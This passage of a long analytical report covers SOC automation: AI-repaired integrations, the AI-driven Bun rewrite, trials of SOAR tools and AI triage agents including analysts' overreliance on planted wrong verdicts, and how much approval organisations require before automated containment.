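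The researchers compared each connector with the tool's own description on nine points, such as its address, its inputs and whether it handles logins. Of the connectors, 82.5% scored high enough to pass. The researchers then filled in dummy values and sent every request to a local test server, where 5.3% failed. This test exposed faults in connectors that had scored well on the first. Only one of the eight products had an interface that anyone could safely test without a login, and all five live requests to it returned the right record. The researchers had no access to working copies of the other seven, and no outside expert reviewed the connectors.

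A program with fixed rules did most of the copying better than the AI pipeline. It scored 99.6% on the nine-point comparison, against the pipeline's 91.5%, and had no AI costs. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, which marked some correct addresses as wrong and counted some useful additions as errors. The AI was mainly useful for labeling the purpose of operations, which it did for 53% of them. A SOC could therefore use fixed rules to copy names and formats and save AI for questions of meaning.

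A far larger job shows what AI can do when good tests exist. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and they translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, but the new version is in daily use. Willison (2026) found it in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer.

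Checking took up much of the project. Bun already had tests that make over a million checks, and because they didn't depend on the program's language, they could be run on both the old and new versions. For each change, at least two other copies of Claude looked for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days, and when he saw a repeated mistake he usually changed the instructions instead of the code. The new version fixed 128 old faults but introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed. Most of the new faults came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The same kind of fault occurs in a playbook when a field keeps its name but changes its meaning.

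Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the code well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. Few SOCs are likely to have such tests for their playbooks. Playbook tests can also mislead, because a test that uses a saved reply from another tool will keep passing after the live tool's replies change. A realistic test of containment needs a spare machine to isolate or a spare account to disable.

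Still, fixing a renamed field is a tiny job compared with translating Bun, and an agent can also write the missing tests. The shortage of test environments should slow this down, but it doesn't mean SOCs will keep spending three hours of an engineer's time on each repair.

### Which costs fall and which move

Repairs should take much less time. If an agent finds the cause and drafts the fix, and an engineer takes 20 minutes to check it, the 600 repairs in the budget take 200 hours instead of 1,800. With shared integrations, the 40 repairs take about 13 hours. Retesting the playbooks then takes longer than the repairs, at 150 hours. Automated tests could do most of that work, but someone would have to build them and find out why they fail.

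Handovers should also get easier. An agent can read a playbook and explain what every branch does, which would save a successor much of those six weeks. It can find the reason for a branch only if somebody recorded it in a ticket or a message.

A SOC may lose part of the saving by adding more automation. Suppose AI cuts the average repair from three hours to 36 minutes, and the SOC responds by growing from 60 playbooks to 300. If each playbook has its own connections, the SOC is again spending 1,800 hours on repairs. Ollmann's advice to keep the number of playbooks small still makes sense even when they take little effort to write.

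AI helps less with immature processes, a problem that 40% of SANS respondents named. An agent can draft a procedure for disabling an executive's account, but people in the company have to agree on who may order it. Once AI has taken over the coding, most of the remaining work is reaching such agreements, keeping facts current and checking results. D3 Security expects people who understand both AI and security operations to be scarcer than the SOAR specialists they replace. That may be true for teams that build their own agents, but a team that buys one mainly needs people who can tell a good investigation from a bad one, and many SOCs already have some.

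### What upkeep should look like by 2028

As before, the probabilities are rough judgements.

1. If SANS repeats its question about SOAR's most challenging attributes by the end of 2028, fewer than 60% of respondents will name engineering effort, down from 68% (70%). It will still be one of the two most common answers (75%), because the question covers deployment as well as repairs.

2. When independent researchers first let AI agents repair broken integrations with at least five live security products, more than 90% of the repairs will work without a person's edits (75%). Agents that can try a request and read the error have a large advantage over the pipeline that Zych and colleagues tested.

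3. At the end of 2027, fewer than a tenth of the integrations in the public registry that Zych and colleagues started will have reached its level for expert review (85%). None had when the paper appeared. AI can add thousands of integrations cheaply, while reviewers need time and access to the products.

4. In Prophet Security's 2027 survey, at least a third of the teams that tried to build their own AI tooling will have scrapped it, replaced it or never put it into use (75%). Better models make it easier to maintain a tool, but they also make it easier to start one that nobody plans to maintain.

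5. In the same survey, fewer than half of AI users will say that they test their agent's verdicts against labelled data or staged attacks (75%). The share was 32% in 2026. A result above 60% would suggest that SOCs are spending some of the hours they save on checking.

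## What tests measured: speed, quality and user preference

Automation is worth maintaining only if it makes investigations faster or better, and early buyers of SOAR had little evidence of this beyond vendors' claims. The US Navy, which was considering SOAR for its own SOCs, paid for a test. It offered $750,000 to the maker of the best tool, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the competition. In the first round, operators judged 11 products from videos. In the second, Bridges and colleagues had people work through investigations with six of the products.

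### Choosing from a video

*A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (Norem, Rice and colleagues, 2021) describes the first round. Nineteen operators from four SOCs watched the vendors' videos, usually for eight of the 11 tools, and rated each tool from 1 to 5. The researchers had calculated beforehand that a reliable comparison would require 59 people, but the sponsor accepted 19.

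Operators gave higher ratings to tools they had used before and to tools with better videos. Operators' occupation and years of experience made no difference. Some rated one tool 5 and another 3, then ranked the second above the first. A company that makes a good product may also make a good video, so the link with video quality doesn't prove that operators were misled. But many companies choose software after watching a demonstration, and these results suggest that these buyers are partly judging the demonstration itself.

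### Six tools against working by hand

For the second round, the researchers built a small company network of about 50 virtual machines, with a SIEM, a ticketing system and the usual sensors. Each vendor had 13 working days to prepare its tool, including seven with access to the network. Vendors also received the procedures participants would follow, so they could write playbooks for those exact tasks.

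Of the 24 participants, 21 came from four Navy SOCs and three from the laboratory's own research team. They averaged about five years' experience, and most tried two or three tools. Between them they completed 68 tests, each pairing one person with one tool or with no SOAR at all, and spent more than 200 hours on investigations. There were five kinds of task:

- deciding whether an alert about a network intrusion was real, and which machines it affected (about an hour by hand)
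- triage of two suspicious files (about 15 minutes)
- a closer look at a suspicious file in a sandbox
- a report in a fixed format on a suspicious network address (at least an hour)
- sharing a finished report with another SOC, which was possible only with SOAR

A script recorded every second which window each participant had open, so the researchers could measure the time taken and count switches between windows. They graded the tickets for accuracy and completeness against a model answer. They also interviewed participants and asked them to rate each tool on 32 points.

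### Faster work, worse tickets

The time needed to triage suspicious files fell from about 15 minutes to almost none, because the tools could fetch the file, look up its VirusTotal score and act on the score without a person. Few SOC tasks suit a playbook so well. Across all the tasks, four of the six tools clearly reduced both investigation time and switching between windows. The other two were about as fast as working by hand.

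All six tools produced worse tickets than people working by hand, which a test of speed alone would have missed. Some tools filled in a field during one investigation and left it blank in the next, and participants may have trusted the tool to complete the form. The next analyst to open the case depends on the ticket, so some of the time saved in the investigation could be lost later. Bridges and colleagues think better configuration and training would fix much of the problem.

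The tickets also couldn't show whether SOAR helps junior analysts work as well as senior ones, which was one of the study's main questions. This is because experienced participants didn't write noticeably better tickets than beginners, with or without SOAR.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to performance. Their favourite tool produced far worse tickets than working by hand and was only average in speed. The fastest tool, which also needed the fewest window switches, got middling ratings. Across all the tests, preference and performance were slightly negatively correlated. Six tools are too few to show that popular software tends to be worse, but the result is a good reason not to choose software based on a satisfaction survey alone.

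Ratings made at installation were also an unreliable guide to investigation speed. Researchers who helped the vendors install the tools rated how well each one took in data, worked with the ticketing system and ran playbooks. Tools rated higher for data and ticketing tended to have faster investigations, but those rated higher for playbooks tended to have slower ones. With only six tools, one unusual tool could produce this result. It is still plausible, because a playbook can look finished while the connections it relies on have gaps.

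Bridges and colleagues write that automation was the feature operators most wanted in the survey before the test, and that participants worried about having too much of it once they had used the tools. One said, "We need to review tickets before closing it out." The survey results reported by Norem and colleagues don't quite match this account, because ten of the nineteen operators ranked playbooks first, and automation of common tasks came second. The difference is small, since playbooks are how SOAR automates tasks, but it makes it less certain that operators changed their minds than that they worried about too much automation.

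### Six tools without the internet

Some SOCs don't have a reliable internet connection, so the researchers also cut each tool off from the internet and gave it a suspicious file to investigate. One tool finished its playbook and completed the ticket, with warnings about the queries that had failed. Three started but then stalled, two with an error message and one without. One ran to the end but gave a wrong result. The sixth, which ran in the cloud, couldn't start.

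The wrong result is the most worrying because it could easily become a silent failure. An AI agent that relies on a model in its vendor's data centre would stop without a connection, like the cloud tool, but one with a local model could keep working with whatever evidence it could still reach.

Short interruptions caused less trouble. When the researchers disconnected the tools, created an alert and then restored the connection, five of the six picked up the events they had missed. One also displayed a notice about the gap.

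### How far to trust the Oak Ridge results

The comparison with manual work rests on little data, because only six of the 68 tests were done without SOAR. Almost a third of the possible measurements were missing, partly because some questions didn't apply without a tool. The researchers used simulated values to calculate the correlations. Nearly all the participants came from the Navy.

The short preparation time probably made the tools look worse than they would after months of tuning in a real SOC. But the vendors sent their own installers and knew the tasks in advance, which few customers can count on. Unless a vendor asked, though, the researchers didn't mention that some intrusion alerts would lack the reference number of a known security flaw, which a playbook can use to look up the flaw's details.

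The Navy wanted to know which tool to buy, so it had no reason to overstate how well SOAR worked. But other buyers can't use the results to choose a product, because the competition's rules kept the tools anonymous.

### Two trials of AI agents

AI agents had a large controlled trial much earlier in their commercial life than SOAR did. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent for Microsoft shortly before the agent's general release. Each of 167 outside security analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. By random assignment, 52 worked without AI and 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but didn't know an agent was involved. Participants earned more for working quickly and accurately.

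The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two errors in each set of 25 by giving one malicious email a verdict of harmless and one harmless email a verdict of malicious.

According to Bono, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is partly calculated, because the analysts in the trial read all 25 emails, whereas Microsoft's product closes those it considers harmless. Bono combined the analysts' results on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. About 83% of the gain came from emails that nobody would have to read. When analysts read everything, those who saw the agent's verdicts weren't measurably faster than those without AI. If the agent makes more mistakes and more of the emails are malicious, the figure falls to 3.1.

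Bono also measured quality. Analysts without AI called about a third of harmless emails malicious, and fewer than half of the emails they flagged were real threats. An agent that clears harmless emails correctly would spare a SOC many false alarms.

Analysts tended to accept the agent's verdict when it cleared an email, but checked it when it flagged one as malicious. When the agent's planted mistake was to clear a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. When the planted mistake was to flag a harmless email, there was no clear difference between the groups.

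Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent clears, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. Whether this is good advice depends on the agent's accuracy. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80, a rate Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts confirm 88% of those, or about 70. If they skip the other 20, the total stays at 70. If they read them, they catch 54%, or about 11 more, for a total of 81. Analysts without AI caught 79% in the trial. The gap between 70% and 79% wasn't statistically significant, and it shrank to four points after an adjustment for experience, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss.

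If a better model flagged 98 of the 100, reading all the cleared emails would catch about one more threat, for the same effort as before. Bono's advice therefore becomes sounder as models improve. A SOC needs to know how many threats its own agent misses to tell which of the two cases applies.

The other trial, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), involved longer investigations. The industry association randomly assigned 148 people with experience in SOCs or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts, either by hand or with Dropzone AI's agent. The first alert was about unauthorised access to cloud storage and the second about failed logins. Those with the agent finished the first investigation 45% faster and the second 61% faster.

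The accuracy results are less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that participants with the agent were 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores from the same study of 97% with the agent against 86% without it, and 85% against 81%, which are relative gains of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different scoring methods, but the smaller gains are much weaker evidence for the product.

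Written quality fell less with the agent. Between the first alert and the second, the completeness of investigations dropped by 29% among people working by hand and by 16% among those using the agent. Reports also got shorter in the manual group but not in the agent group. With SOAR at Oak Ridge, by contrast, automation made the tickets worse. A SOAR playbook can only fill in the fields that its author connected, so it can't write a full account of an unusual case as a language model can.

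Dropzone AI supported the project and is a corporate member of the association, which says the company had no influence on the content. On *Beyond the Hype*, its download page for the study, Dropzone AI advertises "Real alerts" and "No vendor spin", but the alerts were simulated. Both alerts had already reached the stage where a person confirms an attack, so the results don't show how often the agent would dismiss a real attack at triage, the job SOCs most want to give it.

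Participants in both groups were about equally confident in their findings, which Virtualization Review interprets as a sign that those with AI weren't relying on it too much. But overreliance does harm only when the AI is wrong. Microsoft's trial could detect overreliance because Bono had planted wrong verdicts.

### What analysts did with AI in live work

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an agent in a university's working SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as junior analysts for 14 months and built the agent, which gathers evidence and drafts the ticket but can't change any system. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets of their choice. They kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of the tickets but its verdict in only 67%.

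Neither figure measures accuracy, because nobody independent investigated the same alerts. In many of the disagreements, the analysts had local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those came from one rule, which detects software that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Such software is generally suspicious but ordinary on a network full of students. The analysts were probably right, but they could have dismissed an occasional real attack.

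The time savings also rest partly on the analysts' own estimates. The SOC didn't record when an analyst began working on a ticket by hand, so the researchers asked the three heaviest users how long their tickets usually took. One estimated 10 to 20 minutes and had a median of 9.9 minutes with the agent. Another estimated about 15 minutes and had a median of 7.6. The third estimated eight minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and had a median of 20.6.

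All three analysts said the agent saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%. The recorded times don't show a clear saving for the third analyst. The clock kept running through interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was, but the analysts may have chosen tickets that suited the agent.

Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in its first month. They already attached screenshots of evidence to their own tickets, and one insisted on repeating the agent's searches by hand. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots seem to have persuaded them, although the researchers also improved the layout of the drafts during the study. Performance didn't explain the popularity of the participants' favourite tool at Oak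 Ridge, but these analysts had a sensible reason for their preference, because the screenshots made the agent's work easier to check.

The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the study. Neither sells security products, but the researchers were assessing an agent they had built.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined an older and simpler tool: GPT-4, a chatbot model with no access to the SOC's systems. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent it 3,090 queries. They asked about computer commands, such as what a particular one does, in about 31% of the queries, and for help with writing in 22%. They asked whether something was malicious in only about 4%.

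Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to verdicts. This may be less true of agents, because an analyst has to ask a chatbot for a verdict, while Microsoft's agent attaches one to every email. Their study did not measure speed or accuracy. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the study and co-funded it with eSentire, plans to compare two years of logs with outcomes.

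| Study | Who paid | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and colleagues | US Navy, a possible buyer | Timed with and without SOAR | Graded tickets |
| Bono | Microsoft, the seller | Timed, but the main result is partly calculated | Compared verdicts with known answers, including planted mistakes |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Dropzone AI, the seller, supported it | Timed with and without the agent | Graded investigations of two simulated alerts |
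| Banstola and colleagues | US research funders | Timed with the agent, estimated without it | No independent check |
| Singh and colleagues | CSIRO and eSentire, the employer | Not measured | Not measured |

The research survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes rigorous evidence on the costs and benefits of language models in SOCs as still limited. Overreliance on AI was a central concern in interviews with 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), but of the five studies in the table, only Bono's measured it.

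### Why SOCs count incidents

Outside trials, SOCs tend to report what their software already counts, which is probably the main reason the number of incidents handled has been the most common metric in the SANS surveys for ten years. A ticketing system automatically counts incidents and records when each ticket opens and closes. It can't record whether the verdict was right, because somebody would have to investigate the alert again to find out. Managers can also use a high incident count to ask for more staff, whereas they may be blamed if they report missed attacks.

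Average closing times are just as easy to collect, and AI agents make them misleading. Suppose a SOC gets 100 alerts. Analysts need 20 minutes for each of the 90 harmless ones and two hours for each of the ten real attacks, so the average is 30 minutes. An agent then takes over the harmless alerts and closes each in two minutes. The average falls to 13.8 minutes, although the team responds to attacks no faster. If the agent also mistakes one of the ten attacks for a harmless alert, the average improves again, to 12.6 minutes.

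Missed attacks take a long time to count because they are rare. If one in every 1,000 alerts that an agent closes is a real attack, a random check of 100 closed alerts has only about a 10% chance of including one. Analysts would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance, which would take 2,250 hours at 45 minutes each.

Planting attacks, as Bono did, takes much less work. If an agent misses one attack in ten, a SOC that stages 50 harmless imitations has a 99% chance of seeing at least one miss. However, this method tests only for attacks that someone thought of. A second AI model could also re-examine every closed alert and send an analyst the ones where it disagrees. That would find some real misses and take little staff time, but it wouldn't find attacks that both models miss.

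### Which measures will appear

The easiest measures to collect are also the most flattering, so sellers and SOCs will probably keep reporting speed and volume first.

1. The number of incidents handled will again be the most commonly reported metric in the 2027 SANS survey (85%). AI agents will make the count easier to produce and harder to interpret.

2. By the end of 2027, Dropzone AI and Prophet Security will both have published new figures for time saved (95%). Neither will have published the share of real attacks that its agent wrongly closed in customers' live work (80%).

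3. In the next randomised trial with planted mistakes, analysts who see an agent's verdicts will miss more of the attacks it wrongly cleared than analysts working alone (85%). Better models will make such mistakes rarer, but they will also give analysts more reason to trust the verdicts.

4. When researchers without a seller's money first run a controlled trial of a commercial AI SOC agent with at least 20 working analysts, the agent will cut investigation time by 30% or more (80%). The reports will be at least as complete as those written by hand (80%), unlike the tickets from SOAR.

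5. If CSIRO publishes its follow-up by the end of 2028, it won't include a count of the attacks that analysts missed while using AI (80%). Logs show what analysts asked and when they closed a case, but an attack that nobody noticed usually leaves no ticket to compare them with.

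## How much organisations let automation do without approval

Automation saves little time if it has to wait for a person before every step, but one wrong step can take a business offline. Most SOAR users let the software prepare containment actions but required a person to approve them. SOCs have so far treated AI agents much the same way. Software developers, however, give coding agents more freedom as they get used to them.

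### Five levels of autonomy

| Level | What the software does | With the clerk's phishing email |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | Collects evidence | Looks up the link's reputation |
| Recommend | Proposes an action for a person to carry out | Suggests deleting the email |
| Act after approval | Prepares the action and waits for a yes | Deletes every copy once an analyst agrees |
| Act and report | Acts at once and tells a person, who can undo it | Deletes every copy and sends the analyst a list to restore from |
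| Act alone | Acts and records it in a log | Deletes every copy, and nobody looks unless something goes wrong |

A SOC can choose a different level for each action. In the phishing example, Palo Alto Networks' playbook looks up links automatically but waits for an analyst before it deletes anything. Survey questions usually cover "response" as a whole and combine the last two levels, so they miss most of this variation.

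### Where SOAR users stopped

Survey figures suggest that SOCs automated some containment as well as enrichment, although a common summary of SOAR is that they automated only enrichment. In a 2024 SANS survey, only 42% of organisations had automated enrichment. Oliver Rochford, who co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced the acronym SOAR, polled 164 security professionals on LinkedIn in 2021. He reports in *Why Is Automation Failing to SOAR?* that 41% automated the blocking of threats in some form, and 32% did so only selectively. The poll was informal and its question differed from the SANS one, but automated blocking was clearly not rare.

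Daniel Martin, writing for Prophet Security, says his former employer's customers automated containment, and that it was often the first thing they wanted. They expected to use it rarely, but it showed the rest of the company that the response to a serious attack would be fast. However, they insisted that a person approve containment actions before they ran, and "almost nobody wanted them autonomous". Some customers sorted their machines in advance so that an executive's laptop was handled differently from everyone else's.

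Few SOCs let automation act without approval. The *SANS 2024 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2024) asked almost 400 people how they respond to threats, and 68% used semi-automated systems, 23% responded manually and 8% used fully automated systems. In answer to another question, 16% said they had "fully" integrated automated response. A team could give that answer if it had connected every tool but still approved every action, so 8% is probably the better estimate.

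A year later, the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that the 16% had fallen to 13%. The survey had about 300 respondents, so the drop could be chance. Only 3% said they typically respond to a confirmed threat within seconds, down from 8%. An automated response can take minutes for technical reasons, but more of the 13% would probably be responding within seconds if they had all removed people from the process.

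Automation itself had spread in the meantime. The *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019) found that 59% of organisations used little or no automation for key security and response tasks. Demisto's *State of SOAR Report 2019* (2019) found that about 52% used automated playbooks, alone or alongside manual ones. A company that sells automation backed each survey. By 2025, 79% of Lemon's respondents had automated their response at least partly. The survey questions changed too much to measure the growth, but few SOCs seem to have dropped the approval step, even after years of experience with SOAR.

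### When acting at once pays

A simple rule shows when waiting for approval makes sense. Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack, and the software can either isolate the machine at once or wait for a person who will make the right decision.

If the software acts at once and the alert is false, the company pays C, the cost of a wrong action. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × C. If the software waits and the attack is real, the company pays L, the extra damage that the attacker does in the meantime. The expected cost of waiting is p × L. Acting at once is cheaper when

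p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose waiting for approval adds $50,000 to the damage from a real attack. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, mostly in an employee's lost time, so the software should act without approval if the probability of a real attack is above 1%. Wrongly isolating a production server, which customers depend on, costs $100,000, so the probability should be above 67%. The laptop threshold is so low because wrongly isolating 99 laptops costs $49,500, slightly less than the damage added by waiting on one real attack.

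| Case | C | L | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $50,000 | 1% |
| Production server | $100,000 | $50,000 | 67% |
| Server, quick to reconnect | $10,000 | $50,000 | 17% |
| Server, faster attacker | $100,000 | $500,000 | 17% |
| Laptop, faster approval | $500 | $5,000 | 9% |
| Server, faster approval | $100,000 | $5,000 | 95% |

The last two rows help explain why Martin's customers were content to require approval. If an analyst is awake and can isolate the machine with a single click, waiting for approval adds little damage. The same company might want the software to act alone at 3 a.m., when no analyst is awake to approve.

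Waiting for approval does more harm when attackers move faster. Matt Bromiley, an incident responder who teaches for SANS and works at Prophet Security, describes one such attack in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026). Attackers got in through a malicious software package, explored the network and moved to other machines within minutes, using scripts that an AI had probably written. Bromiley notes that SOCs set their on-call rotas on the assumption that attackers take longer. In Lemon's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents typically needed hours or days to respond to a confirmed threat.

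The hardest number to find is p. Rochford points out that spam filters and intrusion prevention systems have acted automatically for decades, and argues that the difficulty is knowing when to act. Spam filters fit the rule well, since a wrongly blocked email usually does little harm and its recipient can often release it.

The rule also treats each alert separately, which makes automatic action look safer than it is. If a SOC received 100 laptop alerts a day and only one was real, isolating every flagged laptop would cut off 99 employees unnecessarily. The IT helpdesk couldn't keep up, and each mistake would soon cost more than $500. A faulty update to one detection rule could isolate every laptop in the company at once. A SOC can limit the damage by requiring approval once the software has isolated, say, ten machines in an hour. Martin saw teams hesitate most over high-volume automation,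 because a slightly wrong playbook caused confusion faster than it saved time.

### Why organisations hold back further

Many SOCs ask for approval even when the rule supports acting, probably partly because people fear blame. An analyst whose playbook disconnects the payment system is easy to blame for the outage, but if the attacker steals more data while the analyst waits for approval, most people will blame the attacker. A manager who weighs an outage ten times as heavily as an equal loss from waiting will want p above 9% for a laptop and 95% for a production server, which may be sensible for the manager but expensive for the company.

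People are especially wary of automated response when it could affect someone powerful. In Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), company engineer Jason Robbins says people's first thought about automated response is that they don't want AI closing the chief executive's account. Robbins, whose employer sells such automation, agrees with them and advises automating the handling of false alarms first.

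Organisations also require approval for some actions because they are hard to undo. An analyst can usually reconnect an isolated laptop in moments, but can't recover an order that was lost when a server went offline while processing it. SOCs can make automatic action safer without buying a better model by making some actions reversible, for example by quarantining a suspicious file instead of deleting it. If a quick undo reduces the harm from a mistake by nine-tenths, the threshold for isolating the server automatically falls from 67% to 17%.

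The SOC may also lack permission to disconnect the production server, which usually belongs to another department. An agent then has to wait while somebody looks for the owner, even if it puts the probability of an attack at 99%. Agreeing beforehand which machines the software may isolate, and at what hours, would remove that wait, but somebody has to negotiate this agreement with every department.

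### The automatic deletion that Target didn't use

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million people. Target had recently bought a detection tool from the security company FireEye that could delete malware automatically. According to the popular account, Target had switched this function off.

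In *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote that Target's security team "neither reacted" to FireEye's warnings nor let the tool remove the malware automatically. The staff relied on press reports and published analyses, and they didn't write that anyone had switched the function off. That stronger claim comes from Bloomberg Businessweek, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Target failed to act on malware alerts and signs of breach*. Two people who had audited the tool's performance after the breach told Businessweek that the team had turned automatic deletion off. Both accounts could be true, but only the second involves a deliberate change to the settings.

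Target had time to act even without automatic deletion. Its antivirus software detected suspicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. FireEye's tool flagged the same server on 30 November, when the attackers installed a program to move card data out of the network, and raised further alerts when they updated the program. The attackers began moving the data out on 2 December. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department on 12 December.

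But people did look at the alerts. A monitoring team in India passed them to Target's main security team in Minneapolis, which, a spokeswoman later said, evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, the Senate staff's phrase "neither reacted" is too strong. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff acknowledged that it could have looked like a false alarm if the tool raised many. The blog post *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) compares the case with the retailer Neiman Marcus, where staff had dismissed almost 60,000 alarms during a breach as false positives.

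The rule assumes that the person who approves the action will decide correctly, which did not happen at Target. Suppose that person dismisses one real attack in ten, and each missed attack costs $5 million. The average loss from waiting for approval during a real attack is then 0.9 × $50,000 + 0.1 × $5 million, or $545,000. The threshold for isolating a production server falls from 67% to about 16%. A company that expects its analysts to miss attacks should therefore let its software do more without approval.

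Automatic deletion might still not have stopped the attack on Target. The attackers installed several versions of their malware and disguised it as a legitimate IT management product, so they would probably have tried again. Target's caution was also understandable, because the company had finished installing the tool only months earlier and knew little about how often it was wrong. Keeping the final decision with the security team requires someone to make it in time, but Businessweek's reporters found that other teams often did the same.

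### What SOCs let AI agents do

SOCs seem to give AI about as much freedom as they gave earlier automation. In a Darktrace survey of security professionals, 14% said AI in their SOC can act independently, including on some fixes, 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Among executives, 18% believed that AI acts independently, so some may be mistaken about their own SOC. The 14% is close to the 13% who reported fully integrated automated response in Lemon's 2025 survey, though the wording differs.

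*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations use AI or plan to. Of these, 39% named automated incident response as a use of AI, but that doesn't show whether a person approves the actions. Only 7% of AI users chose "fully autonomous" when asked how mature their AI deployment was, which the survey defined as operating with very little oversight. Backslash Security sponsored the survey, and Bromiley's employer sells an AI SOC agent.

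Swimlane calculated this survey's often-quoted figure, that only 37% trust AI, by subtracting from 100% the 63% who reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response. The remainder doesn't measure trust, because an analyst can trust a tool with phishing emails and also report that it misses new kinds of attack. A separate question came closer to measuring trust and, by coincidence, also produced 37%, the share who were confident in AI decisions on incident response without human interaction.

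Confidence in AI was highest for classifying threats, at 49%, and near its lowest for confirming that a threat is real, at 30%. More people would let AI respond to an attack than confirm one, which seems odd. The rule may explain this, since a response that does little harm if mistaken doesn't require much certainty. But respondents may instead have counted writing tickets and reconstructing events as incident response.

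Many of these teams couldn't apply the rule, because only 37% track precision, the share of AI alarms that turn out to be real, which is the closest measure of p that most SOCs have. Bromiley suggests running AI alongside existing systems for long enough to see where it goes wrong, which 41% already do. This would also give teams an estimate of p for each kind of alert.

Another widely quoted survey, published in October 2026 by Flashpoint, which sells information about attackers, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 25% of cybersecurity teams use AI agents, 20% are piloting them, 35% are considering them and 20% have no plans to use them. But according to *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* (Gibson, 2026), the 25% refers to threat intelligence teams, which study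 attackers and their methods. Neither article gives the number of respondents. Every percentage in them is a multiple of five, which would always happen with 20 respondents but would be unlikely in a large sample unless Flashpoint rounded its results.

Flashpoint's respondents use agents to retrieve information, rank alerts, block network addresses and update blocklists. Blocking an address counts as containment because it changes a system, but it is easy to reverse and usually affects little. Many respondents remained wary of giving agents more authority. One said that an agent that is "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". The rule implies that this depends on the action, because acting slowly is worse than acting wrongly on a laptop, while the reverse may be true on a production server.

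SOCs may be cautious about the wrong decisions. An agent may need to be more certain before closing an alert as harmless than before isolating a laptop, even though closing an alert changes no system and so seems safer. Robbins recommends starting with closing alerts, and Microsoft's phishing agent already does it alone. Suppose an investigation takes $50 of an analyst's time, and a real attack that the analyst would have caught costs $50,000 if the agent dismisses it. Closing the alert without review saves money only if the chance that it is real is below $50 / $50,000, or 0.1%. The agent should therefore be 99.9% sure that an alert is harmless before closing it alone, but only 1% sure that it is real before isolating the laptop. An employee with an isolated laptop will also complain within minutes, while nobody may notice a wrongly closed alert for months.

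### Agents outside security

When individual users can choose how much approval a coding agent needs, experienced users tend to require less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

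People who dislike the agent stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions probably trusted it more from the start, which may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also notes that some users may just have been changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Even so, SOAR's record shows no comparable move away from approval.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the increase may only reflect experienced users interrupting steps they would otherwise have refused.

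The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, which suggests that users could have given the existing models more freedom earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so these durations are probably out of date. The effect of experience on approval may last longer, because it depends more on people than on models.

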